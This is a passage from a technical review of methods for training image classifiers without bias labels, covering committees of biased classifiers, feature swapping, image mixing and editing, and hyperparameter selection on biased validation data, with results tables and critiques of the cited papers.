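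If 1% of the samples are conflicting, a committee that misclassifies all of them and none of the aligned samples would give the conflicting samples about 34% of the total weight. Kim and colleagues measure enrichment, which is the conflicting samples' share of the total weight divided by their share of the data. Enrichment would be about 34 in this ideal case, compared with about 8 for the early stage of LfF in the worked example above. On CelebA, committees had higher enrichment than single classifiers.

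### The size of the subsets

The LWBC paper does not make clear how large the random subsets are, which anyone reimplementing the method needs to know. It gives the subset size as 10 for BAR and for NICO (a set of animal photographs), 80 for ImageNet-9 (a nine-class selection from ImageNet) and 300 for CelebA, but does not state the unit. The supplement lists the values that Kim and colleagues tried, from 200 to 1,600 for CelebA, also without a unit.

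These numbers cannot be percentages, since 300 is among them. They could be numbers of images in total or per class. NICO has ten classes, so if the classes were equally common, a random subset of ten images would leave out three or four of them on average. A count per class therefore seems more likely for NICO, though the printed algorithm draws random subsets from the whole dataset.

Either way, the subsets are tiny. If the figure for CelebA is a total, each member has 300 of the 162,770 training images, including two or three blond men on average. In each batch, a member uses only the labels of images from its subset, which at a batch size of 256 averages less than one image every two batches. The members can hardly memorise the conflicting samples outside their subsets, which helps explain why LWBC needs neither GCE nor a filter.

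### Feeding the main classifier's knowledge back

After the warm-up and one further pass for f_D, the committee also starts to learn from f_D. For every image outside its own subset, a member adjusts its class probabilities towards f_D's, a technique known as knowledge distillation. A member's total loss is

(1 − λ) · CE + λ · KD,

where CE is the cross-entropy on its own subset, KD measures the difference between its probabilities and f_D's on all other images, and λ is 0.6 for CelebA. Since the subset is so small, nearly all the images a member trains on from this point have f_D's predictions as their targets.

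As f_D learns to classify a conflicting sample, so does the committee, and the sample's weight falls. Samples that f_D still gets wrong keep a high weight. On ImageNet-9, the committee's unbiased accuracy rose along with f_D's, but without distillation it stayed flat or fell.

Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.5% with ordinary training to 64.1% with one biased classifier, 81.3% with the committee and 85.5% with distillation. The supplement breaks these steps down further. Every row below uses the same self-supervised features.

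| Members | Training data of each member | Distillation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | – | no | 38.5 ± 4.1% |
| 1 | all images | no | 64.1 ± 2.4% |
| 1 | random subset | no | 72.7 ± 11.7% |
| 1 | random subset | yes | 77.9 ± 3.1% |
| 40 | all images | no | 78.0 ± 4.3% |
| 40 | random subsets | no | 81.3 ± 2.3% |
| 40 | random subsets | yes | 85.5 ± 1.4% |

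The increase from 64.1% to 81.3% comes from adding members and training each on less data. Going from one member to 40, with each trained on all the data, accounts for 13.9 of the 17.2 points. Training a single member on a random subset also improves on 64.1%, but the results vary so much that the size of the gain is uncertain. Results vary much less with 40 members, as one would expect if the committee averages out the accidents of individual subsets. Distillation adds four or five points with or without a full committee.

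The paper and its supplement describe the 64.1% row differently. In the paper, one classifier's errors get a fixed weight of 50 and all other samples a weight of 1, and the classifier is then trained again. In the supplement, the weights come from LWBC's own weight function and are recomputed at every iteration. A separate version with fixed weights, modelled on JTT, reached 57.7%, with a spread of 11.5 points. It is therefore unclear how much of the first step comes from updating the weights during training.

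The features matter at least as much as the committee. With a frozen network trained on CelebA's own class labels, the full method reached only 61.1%, with a spread of 24.4 points. With features from ImageNet, it reached 76.6%. The CelebA features may do worse because they already separate the training images by class, including many conflicting ones, so the committee makes too few informative errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the random subsets cause noticeable fluctuation on CelebA even with the best features. They also tuned the CelebA settings on a validation set made up only of conflicting samples, so someone had to identify those samples first.

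### Why more bias and less bias can both help

BiasEnsemble is designed to keep f_B as biased as possible throughout training, while LWBC is designed to let its committee become less biased. Both can improve f_D because they compute weights from the biased networks' outputs in different ways.

The relative difficulty score already includes f_D's loss. If f_B behaved like f_D, the two losses would become equal and every score would approach 0.5, so all samples would be weighted about equally, as in ordinary training. LfF therefore depends on f_B staying different from f_D, and BiasEnsemble increases that difference.

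LWBC's weight contains no term for f_D. Without distillation, an image of a blond man that every committee member misclassifies would keep a weight of 50 even after f_D had learned to classify it correctly. Distillation makes the weight depend on f_D's progress. If the whole committee came to agree exactly with f_D, the samples that f_D gets wrong would have a weight of 50 and all others would have a weight of 0.98, which is close to boosting.

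Relative difficulty gives a middling score to a sample that both networks fail on, while LWBC gives it the maximum weight of 50. LWBC's weighting should help with conflicting samples that are hard to learn, but a mislabelled image could keep that weight until the end of training. LWBC's small classifiers on frozen features probably limit the damage, since they have less capacity to memorise individual images than a whole network.

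In both methods the networks are biased at the start, when identifying the samples that contradict the shortcut matters most for training f_D, but the methods differ later. Neither paper tests both on the same features, so the results do not show which approach is better. Adding LWBC's distillation to LfF without changing the weight formula would probably do harm.

### The bias council and other variants

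*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts several biased classifiers inside one network. Its method, Ada-ABC, uses a shared feature extractor with between 2 and 128 output layers, called heads. Each head has its own initialisation and trains on a random subset of the training data, using GCE with q = 0.7. The biased network's output is the average of the heads' predictions. Because the heads share features, they can differ less than separate networks can, and the shared layers still train on every image in any of the subsets.

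Luo and colleagues object to weighting rules like LfF's because they may push f_D too far towards the conflicting samples. In a task with two classes, a network trained only on conflicting samples can learn the reversed shortcut. If most pneumonia images come from one hospital, it could learn that images from that hospital are healthy. Ada-ABC therefore trains f_D to agree with the council where the council is right and to disagree where it is wrong. For two classes, its loss on a sample is

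p · (−log p̃) + λ(1 − p) · (−log(p̃(1 − p) + p(1 − p̃))),

where p is the council's probability for the correct class, p̃ is f_D's, and λ sets the balance between agreement and disagreement.

When the council is certain, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log p̃, if the council is right (p = 1) and λ times that if it is wrong (p = 0). The second case is also a cross-entropy because, with only two classes, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one. With a fully certain council, Ada-ABC is therefore another way to weight conflicting samples by λ. Luo and colleagues set λ to 100 for their pneumonia data with 50 conflicting and 5,000 aligned images per class, which gives the two groups equal total weight.

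They also prove that f_D learns the target if the council relies only on the bias. But in their setting the label always equals the target, so the exact minimiser of ordinary cross-entropy on the same data also predicts the target. The theorem therefore does not explain why Ada-ABC should do better than ordinary training.

When λ is large, the training of f_D depends heavily on the council's confidence. If p, the probability the council gives the correct class, is above 0.5, the disagreement term pushes f_D away from that class. At λ = 100, the value of p̃ that minimises the loss on an aligned sample is 0.91 when p is 0.999, but only 0.50 when p is 0.99 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. A less confident council would therefore teach f_D to misclassify aligned samples, which is a good reason to train the council with GCE.

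More heads generally helped, but the best number followed no obvious pattern. On three versions of the pneumonia data, the best number was 16 when the share of bias-conflicting samples was about 1%, 64 when it was 5%, and 2 when it was 10%. Across seven medical scenarios, Ada-ABC had the highest average score of the methods without bias labels. However, λ and the number of heads were chosen separately for each scenario, so it is hard to credit this result to the council alone.

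*Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) trains two biased networks of the same design, each on samples that the other classifies confidently. If one network has memorised a conflicting sample, the other may still classify it with low confidence, which keeps it out of the first network's training. Neither network trains on samples that both classify with low confidence. The method also averages its scores over the passes through the data, so the result depends less on when training stops. Using more than two networks gave slightly better results but required more computation.

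Committees have not become standard in more recent methods. In the version of their method that does not build on LfF, Ciranni and colleagues pass the groups found by their single f_B to Group DRO. *Bias In, Bias Out?* uses a single helper network and reports results on CelebA competitive with LWBC's. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* is closer to a committee because it uses several representations of the same images. It assumes that the frozen features of an ordinarily trained network often contain enough information about the target. LWBC's poor result with features trained on CelebA's labels suggests that a committee may not be the best way to use such features.

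### What the additional networks cost

BiasEnsemble adds little computation to LfF. It trains five detectors for 500 iterations each, which adds 2,500 iterations, or 5% of a 50,000-iteration run. Each detector also makes one pass over the training set to score it. The detectors train one after another and reuse the same memory, so BiasEnsemble needs no more memory than LfF.

Most of LWBC's additional computing time goes to the self-supervised training of its feature extractor, which happens before the committee is trained. Kim and colleagues note that self-supervised training usually takes longer to converge than supervised training, and they trained a new feature extractor for each of their larger datasets. The 40 small classifiers then need little computation. They train without data augmentation, so one could compute each image's features once and store them. A single graphics processor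 was enough for every dataset.

Ada-ABC also ran on a single graphics processor, and its heads add little computation to the network they share. Searching for λ and the number of heads takes more computation than the heads themselves. In the two-network method of 2021, each additional member is a complete network. All these methods use only f_D after training, so predictions on new images take no more computation than with an ordinary classifier.

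## Making more bias-conflicting examples by swapping features

When 0.5% of the training images in BFFHQ are bias-conflicting, only 96 of the 19,200 show young men or old women. Giving these images more weight adds no new faces, and a large network can memorise them.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue from an analysis of linear models that training favours solutions that require memorising few examples, such as relying on a strong shortcut and memorising the exceptions. They found that in very large models, giving minority groups more weight failed, while discarding part of the majority worked.

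Later experiments found signs of this memorising. In *FairDropout* (2025), the researchers removed the neurons most critical to an image from a network trained on CelebA, one at a time, until the prediction changed. Images from the minority group needed fewer removals. Removing their critical neurons also lowered worst-group accuracy less than removing those of other images, which suggests that these neurons had memorised single images and learned little that applies to new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that interfering with critical neurons greatly lowers accuracy on minority groups but hardly affects the majority.

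### More images or more repetition

DisEnt, also called DFA or LDD in other papers, adds synthetic conflicting examples to LfF. Lee and colleagues published it two years before BiasEnsemble. To motivate it, they tested whether a network benefits more from seeing conflicting images often or from seeing many different ones. They drew the conflicting images in each batch of 256 from one of two datasets, in which 5% or 1% of the images were conflicting. For Colored MNIST, those datasets contain 2,449 and 491 conflicting images, respectively. The table gives unbiased accuracy over three runs.

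| Conflicting share of the dataset | Conflicting share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.77 ± 2.03% | 46.99 ± 0.82% |
| 5% | 1% | 77.97 ± 6.00% | 36.66 ± 0.55% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.19 ± 1.99% | 33.08 ± 0.80% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.91 ± 4.22% | 23.98 ± 0.00% |

Two conflicting images per batch from the larger pool helped more than 128 per batch from the smaller one. Each digit in the smaller pool repeats about every four batches, which makes it easy to memorise, whereas each digit in the larger pool repeats about every 1,200 batches.

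The advantage on Colored MNIST is 10.8 points, but its size is uncertain because there were only three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.00. The 3.6-point advantage on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is more certain because those results hardly vary between runs.

Lee and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the sampling ratio. Repetition still helps. With the larger pool, raising the share of conflicting images in each batch from 1% to 50% added another 10.3 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The additional images were real, so the experiment supports collecting more conflicting images but does not show that synthetic ones are as useful.

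### How DisEnt exchanges features

The aligned images already contain thousands of differently shaped digits. DisEnt tries to separate each digit's shape from its colour inside the network, then recombine shapes and colours from different images:

1. Two encoders turn each image x into two vectors, z_i = E_i(x) for the target attribute and z_b = E_b(x) for the bias attribute. Joined together, they form z = [z_i; z_b].
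2. Two linear classifiers, C_i and C_b, both receive the whole of z and predict the label.
3. The loss of C_b updates C_b and E_b, and the loss of C_i updates C_i and E_i. Neither loss sends gradients into the other encoder.
4. After 10,000 iterations, the method also shuffles the z_b vectors within each batch. Each z_i then sits beside a bias vector z̃_b from a random image, forming z_swap = [z_i; z̃_b], and both classifiers train on these vectors too.

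E_b and C_b play the part of f_B, while E_i and C_i play that of f_D. Before the swapping starts, the loss is

L_dis = W(z) · CE(C_i(z), y) + λ_dis · GCE(C_b(z), y),

where W is the relative difficulty score, computed from the losses of C_b and C_i. The swapped vectors add

L_swap = W(z) · CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ_b · GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ),

where ỹ is the label of the image that supplied z̃_b. The total is L_dis + λ_swap · L_swap. (The paper writes λ_swap for both λ_b and λ_swap, although its settings for Colored MNIST appear to be 10 for the former and 1 for the latter.)

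Suppose that most 0s are red and most 1s are green, and that we swap the bias vectors of a red 0 and a green 1. The first new vector combines the shape of a 0 with green. C_i is trained to predict 0 from the shape, while C_b is trained to predict 1, the usual digit for green. The second combines the shape of a 1 with red, so the target is 1 for C_i and 0 for C_b. If C_i relied on the colour vector, it would get both wrong. Without the new label ỹ, C_b would be trained to predict 0 from green, which would weaken the link between colour and label it is meant to learn.

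The pairs can be chosen at random. In a batch of 256 Colored MNIST images, with 1% bias-conflicting, about 253 are aligned, and random swapping gives roughly nine in ten of those a colour unusual for their digit. This creates about 228 synthetic conflicting examples, compared with two or three real ones. With two classes, only about half the swaps change the shortcut.

The synthetic examples have less influence than these numbers alone would give them, because each is still weighted by the score W(z) of the image that supplied its shape. With the scores from the earlier worked example, 0.09 for an aligned image and 0.8 for a conflicting one, the synthetic conflicting examples together have about ten times the weight of the real ones. If the aligned scores fall to 0.01 as C_b becomes more certain, the two groups have about equal weight.

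A bigger weakness is that swapping breaks the link between colour and label only in z_b. If E_i has also encoded red in the z_i of a red 0, that red remains after the swap and still predicts the label. Only the weighting by W discourages E_i from encoding colour.

### Why the swapping starts late

Early in training, both encoders still mix the two attributes, so a swapped vector may contain red from one image and green from another, or lack a clear digit. Lee and colleagues call such vectors noisy samples and wait 10,000 iterations before swapping on every dataset, which is about 47 passes through Colored MNIST and 33 through BFFHQ. Their ablation adds the parts of the method one at a time, with bias-conflicting examples making up 1% of the first two datasets and 0.5% of BFFHQ.

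| Training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.09% | 25.82% | 56.87% |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.03% | 27.73% | 59.40% |
| Swapping from the start | 72.29% | 32.81% | 61.27% |
| Swapping after 10,000 iterations | 81.73% | 52.31% | 63.87% |

On Colored MNIST, the two encoders and the weighting account for 22 of the 30 points gained, and delayed swapping accounts for the rest. Lee and colleagues write that swapping from the beginning makes performance worse. In their results, this happened only on Colored MNIST, where the drop of 1.7 points is smaller than the spread between runs. On the other two datasets, swapping from the beginning did better than not swapping.

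The 52.31% for Corrupted CIFAR-10 is probably an error. The paper's main results give the full method 36.49% at the same 1% share, and only 51.13% at a 5% share. The ablation's other figures for ordinary training and the full method match the main results. If 36.49% is correct, delaying the swap gained 3.7 points on this dataset instead of 19.5.

### Testing whether the features are separate

Lee and colleagues tested the separation by giving both classifiers test images, first with each image's own bias vector and then with one from another image. They scored C_i on the target attribute and C_b on the bias attribute.

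| Dataset | C_i, own vector | C_i, swapped | C_b, own vector | C_b, swapped | Chance for C_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.08% | 71.40% | 98.07% | 94.29% | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.63% | 35.14% | 74.16% | 76.46% | 10% |
| BFFHQ | 57.40% | 58.40% | 49.00% | 51.60% | 50% |

They take the small changes after swapping as evidence of separation. This is reasonable for Colored MNIST, since C_b recognises the colour whatever the digit. C_i loses nearly five points, so it still uses the colour vector a little.

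On BFFHQ, C_b's accuracy at predicting gender stays stable with swapping because it is already no better than chance without it. If C_b doesn't rely on gender, its losses aren't a reliable way to tell which images conflict with the bias, and swapping z_b may not swap gender either. However, Lee and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn the vectors back into faces, and in their examples gender changes with z_b. z_b may therefore contain some information about gender that C_b doesn't use. They acknowledge that completely separating attributes as complex as age and gender remains difficult.

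An outside test supports this. In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how well the biased part of DisEnt predicts gender on BFFHQ and got 46.20%, compared with 51.07% for LfF's f_B. They also tested both methods on four pairings of target and bias in UTKFace, another set of face photographs. Both methods scored below ordinary training on every pairing, DisEnt by 3.8 to 7.8 points. The researchers left both at their default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

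Feature swapping is still in use. *Robust Embodied Perception in Dynamic Environments via Disentangled Weight Fusion* (2026) applies the same swapping and relabelling to changes of environment, combining an object's features with those of a previous environment. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao and Li, 2026) also keeps two branches, but removes spurious information from them with an explicit projection instead of relying on the training losses to keep it out.

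### Swapping whole images

*BiaSwap* (Kim, Lee and Choo, 2021) swaps the shortcut in the image itself, so a person can inspect the result. The method first trains a biased classifier with GCE and uses it to sort the training images. If the classifier is right about an image, the image's score is 1 minus the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. If it is wrong, the score is that probability. A confident correct answer therefore scores near 0 and a confident wrong one near 1. Images that score above the average are treated as bias-conflicting.

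The score is odd when the classifier is unsure. If the classifier's highest probability is 0.3, a correct answer scores 0.7 and a wrong one scores 0.3. In practice both count as conflicting, because both scores are above the average, which was below 0.1 on all four datasets.

An image-translation network then combines the content of an aligned image with the style of a conflicting one. To make it transfer mainly the shortcut, BiaSwap compares styles in small patches, taken mostly from the regions the biased classifier relies on. For example, the network can turn a picture of a young woman in sunglasses into one of a young man in sunglasses. The final classifier trains normally on both the original and new images.

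On Colored MNIST, the full method reached 86.03% unbiased accuracy. Without the sorting, it reached 43.04%, below the 48.76% of ordinary training. Kim, Lee and Choo explain that swapping between two aligned images only produces another aligned image. This is true of two red 0s, but a red 0 that takes its style from a green 1 becomes a green 0, which is the kind of swap DisEnt depends on. Choosing patches at random instead of by the classifier's attention lowered accuracy by less than two points on Colored MNIST but by almost eight on BFFHQ, where gender occupies only part of the image.

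BiaSwap also preserves accuracy on aligned images, which LfF tends to lose. On BFFHQ, with 1% of the training images conflicting, BiaSwap classified 99.13% of the aligned test images correctly, compared with 59.85% for LfF. The gain on conflicting images was smaller, 58.87% against 55.61%, perhaps partly because BiaSwap sorted the training images into aligned and conflicting less accurately on BFFHQ. The sorting's average recall over the two groups was 71% there and 92% on Colored MNIST, while random sorting would achieve 50%. Kim, Lee and Choo expect the translation to have trouble with complicated combinations of biases and with small training sets.

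### Mixing selected pairs

SelecMix needs neither separated features nor an image generator. It builds on mixup, a common augmentation method that blends two images pixel by pixel and also blends their labels. Hwang and colleagues choose pairs that contradict the shortcut. For each image in a batch, SelecMix finds either the image of the same class whose biased features are least similar, or the image of another class whose biased features are most similar. For a red 0, the partner might be a green 0 or a red 1, both of which are bias-conflicting.

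The new image is λ times the original plus 1 − λ times the partner, where λ is random and at most 0.5. The new image gets only the partner's label. A typical result is three quarters green 0 and one quarter red 0, labelled 0.

An auxiliary network measures the similarity of biased features. Training moves images of the same class closer together and images of different classes further apart. It gives extra weight to pairs that are already close, much as GCE gives extra weight to samples that a classifier already gets right, so images cluster by the shortcut. Hwang and colleagues then added a linear classifier to this network and trained it further. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting examples, it predicted the type of corruption with 93.39% accuracy, compared with 73.01% for LfF's f_B. On BFFHQ, it reached only 59.13%.

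The choice of which examples to pair is essential. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples, ordinary training scored 50.51%, plain mixup 46.19% and SelecMix 83.55%. On BFFHQ, they scored 56.20%, 52.80% and 71.60%, and DisEnt scored 61.60%.

These results complicate the argument from diversity. In SelecMix, most of each new image comes from an existing conflicting image, and Hwang and colleagues describe the method as adding aligned images as noise to the conflicting ones. It therefore creates hardly any new digit shapes, yet it outperformed DisEnt, which is designed to create them. Perhaps the noise is enough to stop the network memorising exact images.

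SelecMix is also limited to partners from the current batch. When 0.5% of images are bias-conflicting and the batch size is 64, about 73% of batches contain no conflicting image. In those batches, the method has to blend aligned images, which can still weaken the shortcut. For example, it may mix some of a young woman's features into a picture of an old man and label the result old.

### Comparing pairs without making new images

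*Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (Park, Chung and Choo, 2024) uses bias-conflicting images to guide f_D toward the relevant parts of an image. For example, it pairs an image of a waterbird on water with one of a waterbird on land. The backgrounds differ, so any features that the images share and that help the network predict the class should belong to the bird.

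The method builds on BiasEnsemble and uses its detectors to make an initial list of conflicting images. It then drops any image for which f_B's loss falls over time, since that suggests the image contains the shortcut. On BFFHQ, 95.63% of the listed images whose loss fell between iterations 1,000 and 50,000 were aligned.

For each position in the first image's feature map, the method finds the most similar position in the partner and computes

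weight = max(c · (2E′/(E′ + E))^τ, 1).

Here c is the similarity, E and E′ measure how much the position and its match contribute to the two predictions, and τ controls the strength of the effect. If a beak contributes 0.2 in the first image and 0.8 in the partner, with c = 0.9 and τ = 1, its features get a weight of 1.44. Additional loss terms then train f_D to make its features more like the strengthened ones.

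At a 1% share, the full method reached 77.56% on BFFHQ, compared with 75.08% for LfF with BiasEnsemble. Removing the guidance towards shared features lowered accuracy to 76.92%, a drop well within the spread between runs. Guidance added slightly more on Waterbirds (1.4 points) and BAR (1.1). Removing the loss term that trains f_D directly on the conflicting partners lowered accuracy more, by 2.7 points on BFFHQ and 3.1 on Waterbirds. Much of the improvement on these two datasets therefore seems to come from finding the conflicting images more accurately and training on them more, which is again a form of weighting.

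Park and colleagues also combined DisEnt with BiasEnsemble, which makes C_b more biased. The combination raised accuracy on BFFHQ from 66.00% to 73.48%, but lowered it on Waterbirds from 60.05% to 54.10%, below the 58.07% of ordinary training. The drop on Waterbirds suggests that an insufficiently biased C_b is not DisEnt's only problem.

### Editing images with pretrained models

Pretrained image generators can add content that the training set lacks, while swapping and mixing only recombine what is already there. Ciranni and colleagues used a diffusion model to make bias-aligned images for f_B, but most of the recent generative methods make bias-conflicting images for the main classifier.

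*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) first has a vision-language model list keywords for every training image. For each class, it keeps the keywords that make the class more likely and selects the one with the highest mutual information, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the class. On BFFHQ, this gives "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones. It then instructs an image-editing model to change only that feature, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. It also makes edits that change the class, such as turning a young woman into an old one. The classifier trains in the ordinary way on the original and edited images.

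BiasEdit works even when the training data contain no conflicting samples, which LfF and DisEnt depend on. On Colored MNIST with a conflicting share of zero, BiasEdit classified 91.28% of the conflicting test images correctly, compared with 0.81% for DisEnt and 2.22% for SelecMix. On BFFHQ, it reached 62.46%, compared with 35.12% for DisEnt. BiasEdit can do this because its pretrained models have already learned from other data that gender and age can vary independently.

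Seo and colleagues also tried generating new images from edited captions instead of editing the originals. The table gives the mean of the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, again for models trained without any bias-conflicting examples.

| Training data | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 50.26% | 68.64% | 58.67% | 58.42% |
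| With images generated from captions | 69.05% | 62.02% | 61.79% | 62.02% |
| With edited images | 93.95% | 80.70% | 77.98% | 74.88% |
| Random sample of the edited dataset, original size | 92.70% | 80.33% | 73.10% | 74.07% |

The last row shows that the gain does not come mainly from having more images. Captions leave out details such as pose and camera angle, so the generated images differ from the originals in many ways besides the shortcut. Edited images keep most of those details.

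The method depends on the keyword being a shortcut. Seo and colleagues exclude the class name, but selecting keywords by mutual information can still pick a genuine sign of the class. If "wrinkles" predicted old age better than "man" did, the method would remove the wrinkles and keep the label "old". It selected sensible keywords when bias-conflicting examples made up 0% to 5% of the data, so the shortcut was almost perfectly predictive, but with a weaker shortcut it could select a real feature instead. Gains were smaller on less controlled data. On web photographs of doctors and nurses, with gender as the shortcut, accuracy rose from 43.98% to 53.08% on bias-conflicting examples and fell from 92.42% to 88.34% on bias-aligned ones.

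Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, confirm that new images need to resemble the originals. They fine-tune a diffusion model on each training image so it can place the same object in a different setting. On NICO, with 229,000 synthetic images, worst-group accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary training and 33.5% for the same number of images generated from plain text prompts. Another generative method, which steers the generator with a classifier's uncertainty, also reached 49.2%. Liang and colleagues use setting labels to balance the dataset, so their method cannot replace LfF where those labels are missing.

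A generator trained only on the biased data can also help. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), the researchers trained generative models on chest X-rays in which patient sex was linked to pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. For each real image, they created a synthetic one with the link reversed, which balanced the data. This improved detection of the condition on unbiased test images at every level of bias tested, including when only some of the training images had labels.

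## Choosing settings and stopping points without bias labels

Plain LfF needs q, a learning rate, a training length and a decay for the moving average. BiasEnsemble and LWBC add the number of biased networks, and DisEnt adds the iteration at which swapping starts. Researchers usually try several values for such settings and keep those with the highest accuracy on validation images, which are kept out of training. On biased data, this tends to pick the most biased model.

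### Published defaults

Nam and colleagues took q = 0.7 from Zhang and Sabuncu's work on wrong labels and fixed the decay at 0.7 as well. They train with Adam at a batch size of 256, and the other settings vary by dataset.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | three hidden layers of 100 units | 0.001 | 100 | none |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.001 | 200 | random crops and flips |
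| CelebA | pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.0001 | 50 | flips |
| BAR | pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.0001 | 90 | random crops and flips |

"Learning from Failure" does not explain how the values in the table were chosen. Its CelebA tests used the official validation images, and it mentions no other images for tuning.

BiasEnsemble uses the same settings for every dataset, regardless of size, and DisEnt always starts swapping after 10,000 iterations. At a batch size of 64, BiasEnsemble's main run of 50,000 iterations makes about 1,800 passes through BAR, twenty times as many as Nam and colleagues made. For LWBC, Kim and colleagues tried committees of 10 to 70 members on CelebA and 20 to 40 on the other datasets. They warmed up the committee for three passes on small datasets and five on large ones, without tuning these numbers carefully.

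### Why ordinary validation data mislead

If 1% of the validation images are conflicting, as in the training set, a model that relies only on the shortcut scores 99%. A fair model that is right 85% of the time on both aligned and conflicting images scores 85%, so selecting by validation accuracy would favor the shortcut model. If the conflicting share is c, the shortcut model scores 1 − c, so the fair model scores higher only when c is above 15%.

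The same reversal would happen with LfF. Nam and colleagues' results on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, with a 1% share of bias-conflicting examples, imply a validation accuracy of about 98% for ordinary training and 58% for LfF, although LfF is far more accurate on the unbiased test set.

Biased validation data can also cause training to stop at the wrong time. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, tracked the accuracy of an ordinary network on Waterbirds. For part of the run, accuracy kept rising on conflicting validation images but fell on aligned ones, and the average temporarily dropped. Early stopping, which ends training when validation accuracy stops improving, could therefore stop the run just as the network began to unlearn the shortcut.

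### What this costs LfF

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained LfF with seven values of q between 0.05 and 0.95 to measure how much worst-group accuracy is lost by choosing settings without bias labels. Their "price of unawareness" is the highest worst-group test accuracy among the candidate settings, divided by the worst-group test accuracy of the candidate with the highest validation accuracy. A price of 1 means that selecting without bias labels gives the same worst-group accuracy as the best candidate.

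| Dataset | q selected | Best q on the test set | Ordinary training | LfF, selected q | LfF, average over all q | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digits, two colours | 0.05 | 0.1 | 55.98% | 2.97% | 2.66% | 5.26 |
| Ten digits, ten colours | 0.05 | 0.75 | 46.97% | 48.45% | 47.04% | 1.29 |
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.75 | 44.86% | 51.14% | 51.68% | 1.32 |
| CelebA (15% of the training images) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 34.81% | 40.00% | 45.56% | 1.68 |
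| BAR (worst-class accuracy) | 0.1 | 0.95 | 29.56% | 29.56% | 32.53% | 1.30 |

The selected values of q are close to zero, where GCE is almost the same as cross-entropy and LfF loses most of its advantage. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the gaps between the results with the selected q and the best q imply that the best q would have reached roughly 67%. On CelebA and BAR, picking q at random would have done better on average than selecting it, and on the other three datasets it would have done about as well.

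The ratio of 5.26 for even and odd digits is less informative because it divides two very small accuracies. LfF did far worse than ordinary training there even with the best q, so choosing q was not the main problem. On the other datasets, the ratios may be too low. Every run, including those with the best q, used early stopping on validation accuracy, so the comparison leaves out most of the accuracy lost by stopping at the wrong time.

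Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) also had trouble with the default q in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. On CelebA, q = 0.7 gave 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on the other groups, and q = 0.1 gave the best unbiased accuracy. On the same dataset, Nam and colleagues used 0.7, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that 0.5 gave the best worst-group accuracy.

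Shrestha and colleagues also varied how biased the validation score was, using

Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α Acc_g / Σ_g p_g^α,

where p_g is group g's share of the data and Acc_g is the accuracy on that group. At α = 1 the score has the bias of the training data, at α = 0 all groups count equally, and below 0 the rare groups count most. In the example with a 1% conflicting share, α = 0.5 gives the conflicting images 9% of the weight, which is still too little for the fair model to win. For each method they trained nine models with different learning rates and weight decays, then selected among them at seven values of α between −1 and 2. On CelebA, the accuracy of the selected LfF model varied widely, both on blond men and on the other groups.

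### How the papers selected their models

Many published results avoid this loss by using bias information for selection. For BiasEnsemble, Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached during each run, which amounts to choosing the stopping point on the test set. For CelebA and BAR, Kim and colleagues tuned LWBC and chose its stopping point by its accuracy on bias-conflicting validation images. The settings they list for CelebA allow 17,640 combinations, so the validation images could influence the result considerably even if they tried only a fraction of those combinations.

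Conflicting accuracy is also risky as the only criterion when there are two classes, because a model that has learned the reversed shortcut scores 100%. Worst-group accuracy would expose such a model.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still chose the checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it does not show how they would perform for a user without group labels.

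The reviewer who objected to the human-defined biases in Nam and colleagues' evaluation also asked, before publication, how they had chosen their settings and whether these would transfer to new data, tasks and architectures. They took q from work on a different problem, which is a reasonable way to choose it, but they do not explain how they chose the learning rates and training lengths. Later results on CelebA suggest that even q does not transfer reliably.

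These methods therefore train without bias labels, but often need them to choose settings and stopping points. Labelling a few hundred validation images still takes much less work than labelling CelebA's 162,770 training images. However, someone first has to discover the shortcut, which may be harder than labelling the images.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) lists LfF, DisEnt and JTT as methods that need bias labels for validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) distinguishes methods that use group labels only for validation, such as JTT, from methods that use none.

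### Selection criteria that need no bias labels

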